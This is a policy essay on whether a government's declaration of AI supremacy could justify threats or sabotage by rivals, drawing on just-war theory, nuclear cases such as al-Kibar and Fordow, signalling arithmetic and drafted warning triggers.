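| Evidence of a plan to use AI against another state | Passes only when the attack is about to begin | Probably passes | May pass, if the attack is likely and this is the last good chance to stop it |

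MAIM mostly concerns the middle row. Hendrycks and Khoja describe states sabotaging projects that they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival", but perceiving a threat does not provide an objective basis for acting on it, and a model still in training is several steps from an attack. The Security Council's unanimous condemnation of the Osirak raid suggests that governments do not readily accept hostile words and an unfinished project as enough to justify an attack. In the last row, the plan has to involve something like an armed attack, such as blinding a rival's missile-warning system. Taking over its export markets would not qualify.

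In another part of its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which its survival is at stake. That passage concerns which weapons a state may use once it is entitled to defend itself, so a government that feared for its existence could not cite it to justify acting earlier.

### Walzer's three conditions

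The American political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, would let a state strike somewhat earlier than Webster did. He requires a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. He says the "boastful ranting" of political leaders is not in itself a threat, and neither are insults or provocations. He also excludes the preparations of an ordinary arms race, unless they break a limit the states have agreed to, formally or tacitly. The United States and China have not agreed to any such limit on AI research.

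Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 29 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the war, but he still judges the Israeli attack legitimate. Egypt could keep its regular troops on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long.

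Walzer thinks Nasser's speech made Israel's attack much easier to justify, but he gives more weight to the fact that the Egyptian troop movements "served no other, more limited goal". A large data centre usually does serve a more limited goal, so a speech about AI dominance would do less to justify attacking it.

The example also shows how easily a government can misjudge the danger of waiting. American intelligence had told President Lyndon Johnson that Israel would win even if Egypt attacked first. Israelis were afraid, and had dug thousands of graves in their military cemeteries, but their country's position was probably stronger than most of them knew.

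### Whether supremacy is an injury

A leader who seeks supremacy may not intend to injure anybody. A company that takes its competitor's customers harms the competitor but does nothing wrong, and states compete for industries in much the same way. International law permits even military superiority. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no general rule limits a state's armaments beyond the limits it has accepted. If a country may lawfully arm itself more heavily than its neighbours, it is hard to see how wanting better AI could be an act of war.

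A strategic monopoly is more troubling, because its owner could disarm or destroy other states whenever it chose. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, a state that put all others at its mercy would make them less free even if it never used its power. This is a good argument that domination is wrong, but a weaker one for bombing, because most countries are already within range of nuclear weapons they could not stop, and few people think this entitles them to attack the owners.

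Older writers on war disagreed about how far an enemy's ambition could justify striking first. *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword* (Clough and Stiltner, 2007) names the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius among those who resisted treating fear of an enemy's intentions as grounds for a first strike. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, writing in 1758, was more willing to accept it. Walzer contrasts his own conditions for striking first with Vattel's, which were growing power, earlier signs of "rapacity and ambition", and a refusal to give guarantees for the future.

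MAIM follows Vattel fairly closely. The training project corresponds to his growing power, the declaration to his ambition, and a government's rejection of inspection to his refusal of guarantees. Vattel had in mind the War of the Spanish Succession, which a European coalition began in 1701 partly to stop France from dominating the continent. He later admitted that the allies had been too suspicious.

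### Luban's exception for rogue states

In a 2004 article (partially translated into Russian as Luban 2016), the American legal philosopher David Luban argues for a narrow right of preventive war. He supports a general ban on striking first because it reduces the number of wars. Almost every rising power has a neighbour with reason to fear it, so a general right of prevention would make wars frequent and routine. But he would make an exception for wars against rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do serious harm. He thinks an attack by such a state is likely enough to be treated much like an imminent one.

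A declaration could help establish the ideology, which is one of the four signs, but not the record of violence. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's account of which country had such a record.

Luban excludes two kinds of danger that matter for AI. The first is a threat to a country's interest in a rising standard of living, so a country could not justify war over lost markets. The second is a threat whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. That seems to exclude half of the case for MAIM, the danger that a well-meaning government will lose control of its own system.

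The main reply to Luban is that no impartial body decides which states are rogues, so each government will find them among its enemies. The White House's 2002 definition included states that "hate the United States". A government that expects the label also has a reason to arm faster or strike first. Other critics argue that a state that has not attacked anyone, or begun to, has done nothing to lose its right not to be attacked. *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* looks instead to how certain an unjustified violation of rights is. In the invented example, the speech and the requisitioned cluster together brought the chance of a real bid to 51 per cent, far from certainty.

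### If waiting forfeits any defence

All these tests may seem to fail for superintelligence, because they require a state to wait on the assumption that it can normally still defend itself when an attack is close. If a rival's superintelligence could disable every defence at once, the last chance to resist would come during training, perhaps months before anyone planned an attack. On this argument, imminence is meant to show that force is necessary, so a state should not have to wait for an imminent attack when waiting would make defence impossible.

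The argument is serious, and it fits both Walzer's third condition and Bethlehem's question about later opportunities. But it leaves out whether the rival intends an attack and how likely one is. Without those limits, it would also apply to ordinary industry. By 1890 the United States was making more steel than Britain, and a British planner could have foreseen an American navy that Britain could never match. The argument would have justified bombing Pittsburgh to prevent this. The Americans did build that navy, but they did not use it against Britain. In 1914 German generals argued that Russia's army would be too strong to defeat once it completed its expansion in about 1917, and this belief helped persuade them to accept war while they thought they could still win. Today a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it is barred from selling them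 to China. If the prospect of falling permanently behind were enough to justify force, China would be justified in attacking ASML's factory.

Defenders of MAIM can answer that an industrial lead grows slowly and leaves the other side's nuclear weapons working. The difference is real if superintelligence arrives as fast as they expect and can defeat a nuclear deterrent, which Fearon doubts. The exception would therefore depend on two disputed forecasts, which each government would judge for itself. Since the United States and China could both reach the same conclusion, each might claim a right to attack the other.

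High enough stakes would also make the declaration irrelevant. Suppose, again with invented figures, that falling under a rival's control would be 50 times as bad for a country as the war a strike would start. If the strike were sure to work, striking would have a lower expected harm than not striking once the chance of a real bid passed 2 per cent. In the earlier example that chance was about 5 per cent even if the rival kept quiet, so the adviser's government would have had grounds to attack a country that had never mentioned supremacy.

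*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would write a version of the argument into law. Article XII treats the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to every party and invokes the right of self-defence. A party could take "necessary and proportionate" action if it had credible evidence that a state is carrying out forbidden work or "imminently intends" to. An executive council would review the action afterwards. A general speech about leading in AI would not meet that standard of evidence. Countries that joined would have agreed to the kind of limit Walzer had in mind, so breaking it could count as a threat. But the article also covers countries that stay out, and a treaty cannot take away a non-member's protection under the Charter, so if China did not sign, the parties would have no more right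 to attack its data centres than they have now.

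## How punishing declarations encourages concealment

Even an unlawful threat may change what governments say. The adviser's estimates have so far used the rates at which governments declare their ambitions when nobody punishes them for it. If a rival began to answer declarations with threats of sabotage, fewer governments would make them, and the governments that stopped might be those whose declarations were most useful to hear.

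### Who stops talking first

A government normally loses almost nothing by declaring that it seeks AI supremacy. Once a foreign government threatens to attack over such declarations, the speaker's expected loss is the added chance of an attack multiplied by the value of what the attack would destroy. Suppose a declaration raises the chance of sabotage by 5 percentage points. A government making a serious bid for supremacy values its programme at 1,000 units, so its expected loss is 50 units. For a government that values its modest programme at 100 units, the expected loss is 5. If each would gain 20 units from the applause, the serious government stops making declarations and only the government with the modest programme continues.

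Rivals then lose the information the speech would have contained, including details that analysts can check, such as a deadline or the department in charge. Once they realise that serious contenders for supremacy no longer declare their ambitions, they also start to treat silence as suspicious, much as Hendrycks and Khoja already treat a refusal of transparency.

In the invented example, 80 per cent of real bidders and 60 per cent of other governments declared, and a declaration raised the chance of a bid from 10 to 13 per cent. Suppose the threat cuts those shares to 20 and 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 governments, 100 are making a bid, and 20 of them declare, as do 270 of the other 900. About 7 per cent of the governments that declare (20 of 290) are then making a bid, compared with about 11 per cent of those that stay silent (80 of 710), so a declaration is now mild evidence that a government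 is not making one. A state that threatened everyone who declared would threaten 20 real bidders and 270 governments that were not bidding, and it would miss the other 80 bidders.

The adviser learned little from declarations to begin with, so she loses less than these figures may suggest. The greater danger is that she keeps using the old rates and puts the chance of a bid after silence at 5 per cent, when it is really 11.

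The threat could instead make declarations better evidence of a real bid. A politician who only wants applause may stay quiet to avoid a quarrel with a nuclear power, while a government making a real bid may have to declare it to get money from a legislature. If 60 per cent of real bidders still declared but only 10 per cent of the others did, a declaration would raise the estimated chance of a bid to 40 per cent.

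| Effect of the threat | Real bidders that declare | Others that declare | Chance of a bid after a declaration | Chance of a bid after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Silences real bidders more | 20% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| Silences idle boasters more | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

Whether punishing declarations leads a government to conceal its ambitions depends on how much it needs to speak publicly and how much silence would protect it. Kennedy had to ask Congress openly for the money to reach the Moon, but during the Second World War Franklin Roosevelt's administration hid the cost of the Manhattan Project from most of Congress. Today the Chinese government could probably fund a bid for AI dominance quietly more easily than the American government could. Silence protects a government only if its rivals would not discover the programme anyway. If they already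 know about it and will judge it by its data centres, the government has little to gain from silence.

### Syria's hidden reactor

Nuclear programmes offer the best evidence of how governments behave under threat, although the threats were made against nuclear plants rather than in response to speeches. Syria never announced the reactor it built with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials told reporters that construction began around 2001. The builders chose a canyon and raised an earth bank to block the view from below. The reactor hall had the same outline as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, so they disguised it with thin outer walls and a false roof.

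By 2003 American analysts thought the two countries were probably working together on something nuclear, but did not know where. After a tip about the region in 2005, they searched satellite images and found a large building with no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling system. They identified it only in the spring of 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building and matched its doors and windows to the satellite images. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

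Syria then hid what was left. Workers removed equipment at night or under tarpaulins, blew up the ruins in October, buried them and put a new building on top. President Bashar al-Assad called it "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Syria gave inspectors the access they wanted only after Assad fell in December 2024. They have since found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026).

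Syria did not declare its reactor, so an adviser who waited for a declaration would have missed the programme. Syria had good reason to expect an attack if it announced the reactor, since Israel had bombed Osirak and promised to do the same to other enemies. But Syria would also have wanted to keep inspectors away from a reactor that could make plutonium for weapons, so the case does not show how much of the secrecy was due to Israel's threat.

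### Fordow

In an October 2009 letter, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran blamed "the augmentation of the threats of military attacks" for its secrecy about a second enrichment plant. The plant, Fordow, was in a mountain tunnel near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran had told the IAEA on 21 September that it was building the plant, four days before the American, British and French leaders exposed it in public. Iran wrote that its main plant at Natanz was among the threatened targets, so in the second half of 2007 its atomic agency had obtained a protected site where enrichment could continue after a strike.

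Iran had received threats. In December 2006, American media reported that a second aircraft carrier group was going to the Gulf as a message to Iran, according to Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009). In March 2007, Iran stopped applying a rule that required it to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

However, the dates only partly fit Iran's account. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the agency that design work had started in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* reports that Iranian officials said the tunnel was not originally meant for enrichment, citing as evidence that they had to change the number of centrifuges in each group to fit the space. A different original purpose could explain the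 early digging but not the design work. A buried plant would also have suited a government that wanted to make bomb material in secret, and Iran may have had both motives.

The late disclosure made other governments suspect that Iran was hiding more. The IAEA wrote that it was now less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants, and it asked Iran to confirm that there were none. Yet Mahmoud Ahmadinejad kept boasting about enrichment while engineers were fitting out Fordow. Iraq also hid its nuclear work after the Osirak raid. These cases are fairly good evidence that threatened governments hide their plants, but much weaker evidence that they stop talking about their ambitions.

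### Why inspection can help an attacker

A government with no weapons to hide may still refuse inspection, because the inspectors could learn things that would help an enemy attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain in which one state promises not to arm and another checks that it hasn't. The checks must reveal enough to catch cheating, but they may also reveal where the inspected state is weak. If the inspecting state insisted on a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, but any chance above 50 per cent required inspections that left the other state dangerously exposed, no level of inspection would satisfy both. In the model, if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

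Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly because he feared a coup, and that Charles Duelfer's investigators were wrong to stress his wish to deter Iran. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to co-ordinate with plotters. The Iraqi office responsible for concealing weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not examine its weapons work without learning how to reach him. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether accepting a new inspection request would put the regime at risk. American officials mostly took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons.

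Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and its safety depended on nobody knowing. A country behind in AI might refuse inspection for the same reason.

Inspecting an AI data centre could also show a saboteur its layout and security. Under MAIM, the government asking for access would already have said that it was prepared to sabotage what it found.

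### What AI developers might stop saying

No government has announced that it will sabotage AI projects because of what their owners say, so nobody has seen how developers would react. Developers already do some of the things that such a threat might encourage, but for other reasons.

| Response | What happens already | What a threat might add |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Laboratories keep research from commercial rivals | Governments put the most advanced work behind security clearances |
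| Dispersed or hardened computing | Developers use many sites, largely because of power and cost | Developers choose sites that are hard to attack |
| Softer official language | Chinese officials condemned technological hegemony before anyone proposed MAIM | American officials stop saying "dominance" |
| Less candour from laboratories | OpenAI publishes a target date for an automated AI researcher | Companies keep targets and warnings to themselves |

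Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealment, deception, hardening and duplication among the ways to discourage a preventive attack. He warns that a state must pay for most of these measures in advance and that they may slow its AI work. Softening its public language costs much less, so a state would probably do that first. A government could seek dominance while talking about faster scientific discovery, the kind of language used in the Genesis Mission order.

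Less candour from laboratories would do more harm. Foreign governments know roughly when OpenAI hopes to automate research because the company has announced a target of March 2028. If the announcement brought a threat, OpenAI could delete the date and continue the research. It might keep announcing its goals anyway, because ambitious goals help private companies attract investors and staff, but a state laboratory has less need to attract them this way.

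Threats might also discourage companies from warning about danger, since a company that says its system is hard to control is also saying that the system is powerful. Other states would then know less about the risk of a developer losing control of its AI.

Threats would also make secrecy harder to interpret. Take the silent governments in the invented example, 11 per cent of which are making a bid. Suppose that 90 per cent of bidders close their laboratories to foreigners, and that fear of sabotage raises the share of non-bidders that do so from 20 to 60 per cent. A silent government that has closed its laboratories then has about a 16 per cent chance of being a bidder. If the adviser still used the old 20 per cent figure, she would put the chance at about 36 per cent, and might recommend a threat in response to closures that her own side's threats had caused.

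### How much could be hidden

Supporters of MAIM can reply that a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, whatever its owner says. Foreign intelligence services found both al-Kibar and Fordow before they were operating. This is a good answer to the fear that whole programmes would vanish, but outsiders would still struggle to learn what they were for. Coe and Vaynman explain that the great powers could limit battleships between the wars without inspectors because spies could see the ships being built and could not mistake them for civilian ones. Spies can see a data centre just as easily, but they may find its purpose as hard to identify as that of the building at al-Kibar.

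Besides threats, Hendrycks and colleagues propose "transparency into datacenters", clearly communicated steps of escalation, and AI sites far from cities. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles suggests that such transparency may be possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union also decided that narrower inspections would do little military harm. To do the same for AI, governments would need a way to detect forbidden research without exposing the rest of a laboratory's work.

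Syria did become more open under threat in 2026. Israel had bombed the entrances to a hidden store of material from the old reactor project and threatened to strike again, according to Gungor (2026), in *IAEA to remove nuclear material from clandestine Syrian site*. Syria agreed to let the IAEA deal with the material, although its foreign minister said it would stay in Syrian custody under the agency's supervision, according to ABC Color's *Siria custodiará el material nuclear encontrado en su territorio* (2026). But Syria's new government was giving up little. Its officials had not known that the site existed, according to a report relayed in The Jewish Chronicle's *US brokers deal for atomic agency to remove ‘dirty bomb’ material*. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheavals such as changes of leadership can make arms control possible, and Syria seems to be an example. A government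 racing for AI supremacy would have far more to lose by opening its laboratories.

Quieter rhetoric might also calm the race. Khrushchev's boasts gave Americans reasons to build more missiles, and a president who never promises dominance gives his ministries no slogan to build a programme around. Silence can also help in a crisis. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, American officials explained that they had said nothing publicly about the strike on the reactor for seven months because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. But Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict, so a country that kept racing while its leaders spoke softly would reassure few people. A leader who stops boasting because of a threat also has a reason to withhold facts about his country's AI programme, which a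 leader who stopped by choice could still publish.

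## Choosing a response to a declaration

The adviser has estimated how likely it is that the rival is making a real bid for dominance, but her minister cannot decide how to respond from that probability alone. The probability that would justify acting depends on how much harm would come from acting against a bid that isn't real and from ignoring one that is. A 1 per cent chance of a crash would keep most people off an aircraft, but a 13 per cent chance of rain is no reason to postpone a wedding.

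### How likely a bid must be

Let B be the loss that acting would avert if the bid is real, after subtracting the cost of acting, and let C be the harm that acting would do if there is no bid. If p is the chance of a real bid, acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. It is better than doing nothing when

p > C / (B + C).

If B is three times C, the threshold is 25 per cent. In the invented example, the speech alone brought the chance of a real bid to 13 per cent, so the adviser should recommend against a threat. The speech and the requisitioned cluster together brought it to 51 per cent, well above the threshold.

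If B is nine times C, the bar falls to 10 per cent, which was her estimate before the rival's leader spoke. The speech raises her estimate above the bar, but so would almost any other evidence pointing the same way, however weak.

| B compared with C | Bar | After silence (about 5%) | After the speech (13%) | After the speech and the cluster (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Don't act | Don't act | Act, barely |
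| 3 times | 25% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 9 times | 10% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| 20 times | Just under 5% | Act | Act | Act |

Without other evidence, a declaration changes the decision only if B is between roughly 7 and 18 times C. Below that range, the declaration is too weak as evidence to justify acting, and above it, the adviser would act even without a declaration. An official who says that a declaration alone justifies a threat is therefore making a claim about how large B is relative to C, and the minister should ask him to defend it.

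An adviser deciding whether to answer a declaration with a threat has to weigh the benefit of deterring a real bid for supremacy against the cost of threatening a country that isn't making one. Nobody can measure the benefit. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about superintelligence, it could be enormous. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, it is much smaller for a country with well-protected nuclear forces. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people easily overstate the military advantage of getting AGI first, because enemies adapt and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a major war decisively. The cost is also uncertain, since it includes some chance of war between nuclear powers over a programme that threatened nobody. The adviser should write down her ratio of benefit to cost before she estimates the chance of a bid,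 so that she cannot adjust the ratio afterwards to get the answer she wants.

The rule also assumes that acting works. If B is three times C but sabotage would avert the loss only half the time, the threshold for acting rises from 25 to 40 per cent. At a quarter of the time, it rises to about 57 per cent, and even the speech and the cluster together do not meet it.

The minister can usually wait for better evidence, too. Suppose again that B is nine times C and that 1,000 governments are in the rival's position. Of these, 620 make the speech, and 80 of the 620 are making a bid. If C counts as one unit of harm, acting against all 620 at once averts 720 units and causes 540, for a net gain of 180. Waiting to see which of them take over a cluster means acting against only 110, of which 56 are making a bid. The net gain is then 450 if late action works as well as prompt action, and waiting is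 still better if late action averts only about half as much harm per bid. If AI research could accelerate so fast that a rival became unbeatable within weeks, late action might avert nothing, and there would be no case for waiting.

### What leaders believe about the stakes

Governments will act on what their leaders believe is at stake. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

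The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, lists four variables that affect the risk of such an attack: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available kinds of attack would work, how much they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands. The risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to develop it.

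A declaration of supremacy mainly affects the last variable, because a leader who says he wants to dominate other countries seems likely to make demands of them later. It may also affect the first, if foreign leaders believe what he says about how powerful the technology will be. The declaration gives them no information about whether an attack would succeed or how much the attacker would lose, and those two variables may be keeping the overall risk low.

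The finding about monopolies matters to a country that has fallen behind. Suppose a rival already has AGI and its leader says that no other country will be allowed to build it. That statement is closer to a threat of attack than one saying only that the leader's country will win the race, even though neither uses the word "dominance."

Clark infers from the paper that telling leaders how powerful AI may become, which seems obviously right, could also make them more willing to attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential to an insecure rival. He admits that Washington's statements have little influence compared with those of companies that need to excite investors.

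Exaggeration can encourage racing as well as attack. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to speed up AGI development at the expense of safety. They are more likely to speed up when they think the benefits of being first exceed the risks of haste, and a president who boasts about the prize makes that belief more likely. When the risks look larger, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. The model assumes that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, which is unlikely for Washington and Beijing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

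A government that is behind in AI may also have little wish to attack. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early research, then copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would destroy the research China hoped to copy. If that is Beijing's plan, American declarations of dominance would give it more reason to spy on those companies than to attack them.

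### Responses short of a threat

The mildest response is to ignore the declaration. This has no immediate downside, and it is reasonable when a politician with no control over an AI programme is talking to voters.

Asking for clarification takes little more effort. The adviser's embassy could ask whether the rival government means "dominance" as a larger share of the market or as an advantage it would deny to everyone else, and whether it would accept limits on AI research that runs without people. The rival can lie, but the adviser could compare a specific answer with its later conduct. The question also gives a leader who was boasting a chance to say privately that he meant exports.

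The United States and China announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, which would be an obvious place to ask about a declaration. There are few public signs of progress, and Xi was still asking for more communication on AI's safety risks when he met Trump in November. Officials may have made more progress in private.

Such a channel also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident channel is probably better suited to accidents than to questions about ambition. If a Chinese data centre failed and Beijing suspected sabotage, both governments would want to establish quickly that the Americans had not caused it, but they have less interest in being candid about whether they seek a permanent lead.

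Watching the rival more closely is usually worthwhile after a serious declaration, because it can strengthen or remove a weak reason for concern. Mazarr expects intelligence on AI progress to become more important than reporting on foreign armies. Mueller also wants governments to get better at identifying who is behind a cyberattack, since this would discourage covert sabotage without threatening anyone.

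Reassurance is a better response if the rival's ambition comes partly from fear. A government could promise not to attack the rival's AI projects, as Mazarr proposes, or offer joint research and more openness about its own laboratories. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because Washington and Beijing trust each other too little. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly and that foreign officials can nearly always find a remark that confirms their suspicions. He thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits continue only while the other side behaves well. A continuing supply of chips that the government can cut off is therefore more useful than a single concession.

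These milder measures have a low C, so even a small chance of a real bid can justify them. They also leave the minister free to do more later.

| Response | What it could achieve if the bid is real | Harm if there is no bid |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the speech | Nothing | None |
| Ask for clarification | A specific answer to check later | Some embarrassment |
| Watch more closely | Earlier and better evidence | The rival may mistake spying for preparation to attack |
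| Reassure | Less fear driving the race | Concessions for which the rival gives nothing back |
| Warn conditionally | The rival may stop short of the line | A confrontation, and a promise that may be costly to keep |
| Sabotage | Delay | Retaliation, perhaps war, and a more determined rival |

The largest step in the table is between reassurance and a warning, which needs nearly as much evidence as sabotage.

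### Escalation and resilience

Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that escalates from covert interference with AI training to more open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. Starting with the mildest step gives the target a chance to back down before a physical attack, and a government can more believably threaten a small harm than a war.

The covert rungs may fail to deter, however, because the target may not know that it crossed a line. A laboratory whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, not a foreign government, and run the training again. If the saboteur claims responsibility, it gives up the deniability that made the low rungs safer. Covert sabotage may still delay the work, but a saboteur that wants to change the other government's policy has to acknowledge the sabotage and accept more risk.

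Mueller considers the same contest from the position of a government that fears a preventive attack on its AI. He groups its options into three strategies: protecting its AI industry so that attacks fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival so that it sees less need to attack. For an adviser considering a threat, these are also ways her target might respond.

A state threatened with sabotage could harden its data centres to make the sabotage less effective. Mueller's first strategy also includes striking the enemy's means of attack before it can use them, so a rival whose laboratories are threatened might attack the threatener's cyber forces first.

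Retaliation in kind may not deter her government if it is losing the race, because both sides would lose their AI programmes and the leader would lose the better one. The rival would have to threaten something worse than equal damage to AI, such as an attack on the economy. Mueller doubts that states would always believe such threats in response to small or deniable sabotage. Reassuring her government would avoid these dangers, but it partly conflicts with protection, because, as Mueller points out, a country cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it exposed to reassure its rivals.

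The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, focuses mainly on protection and draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as adversaries acquire them. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out and to keep as many options as possible afterwards. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down.

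Resilience suits an adviser who cannot tell whether a declaration is sincere, because spare data centres and secure networks are useful either way. They also protect against attacks unrelated to a bid for dominance, such as Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. Resilience does little harm if there is no bid, so the decision rule doesn't require a high value of p to justify it.

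Private companies may refuse to pay for protection they don't think they need. A more serious objection is that resilience would protect the country only until a rival built a superintelligence that could defeat every defence at once. Frelinger and Mueller's argument is stronger if AI advances in steps that leave time to develop countermeasures, as Mazarr expects.

### Threats need an assurance

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. If he expects to be shot anyway, he has no reason to stop. A government that threatens a rival's AI project must therefore convince the rival both that it will act if the rival crosses the line and that it will leave the project alone if the rival doesn't.

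The two promises can undermine each other. A state that builds cyberweapons and rehearses their use makes its threat more believable, but it also looks more likely to attack no matter what the target does. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. Libya shows why governments worry about it. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. NATO intervened because of his attacks on the rebellion, not the old programmes, but North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

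Giving a believable assurance is especially hard when a statement triggered the threat. A leader can retract the statement, but a government that took it as proof of his real aims will probably dismiss the retraction as a lie told under pressure. That government then has no reason to withdraw its threat, so the leader gains nothing by complying.

A president can discipline his ministers, but in a democracy he cannot silence legislators, candidates or company heads, and a foreign government might treat any of their remarks as a new violation. The two governments could also disagree about how a statement was translated, as people have over Ahmadinejad's threat to Israel, or about what an American official means by "super intelligence".

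### Two draft triggers

Suppose the minister insists on a warning anyway. The adviser could draft one about what the rival's leaders say:

> If your leaders declare that they seek dominance in AI, we will stop selling you AI chips.

Or she could draft one about something the rival does:

> If your government takes a computing cluster of more than 100 megawatts away from commercial customers, and does not let agreed inspectors check its use within 60 days, we will stop selling you AI chips. We will resume sales once the inspectors confirm that the cluster is not being used to automate AI research, or once commercial customers have it back.

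Both drafts threaten to stop chip sales because her government can normally do that lawfully, whereas a threat to bomb the cluster would probably be unlawful. Using the same penalty in both also makes the triggers easier to compare. The invented example gives a rough idea of how each trigger would perform if the threat didn't change governments' behavior. For simplicity, every government in the example that takes over a cluster also refuses inspection. A third policy would require both the declaration and the act.

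| Out of 1,000 governments | Declaration | Takeover of a cluster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bidders penalised, of 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Others penalised, of 900 | 540 | 90 | 54 |
| Net result if B is three times C | Loss of 300 | Gain of 120 | Gain of 114 |
| Net result if B is nine times C | Gain of 180 | Gain of 540 | Gain of 450 |

The act is a better trigger than the declaration at either level of stakes. It misses ten more bidders but spares 450 governments that are not making a bid. Requiring both makes the result slightly worse, because it spares another 36 of these governments but misses 14 more bidders.

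The second draft gives the target two ways to comply, and outsiders can check both. Commercial customers would notice losing the cluster and getting it back. The two governments would have to agree on an inspection method before the 60 days began. A government that had requisitioned the computers for weather forecasting could then show this and keep them.

The 100-megawatt limit is invented, like the other figures, and would need regular revision as algorithms improve. Mueller warns that an exact red line makes a threat more believable but shows the rival how close it can safely go. A government could build a new cluster and never offer it to customers, or spread the work over several clusters of 90 megawatts. If such evasion cut the share of real bidders that meet the trigger's conditions from 70 to below 30 per cent, the second draft would also do more harm than good when B is three times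 C. Evading the second draft would at least cost the rival money and perhaps slow its research, whereas its leaders could evade the first draft just by choosing another word.
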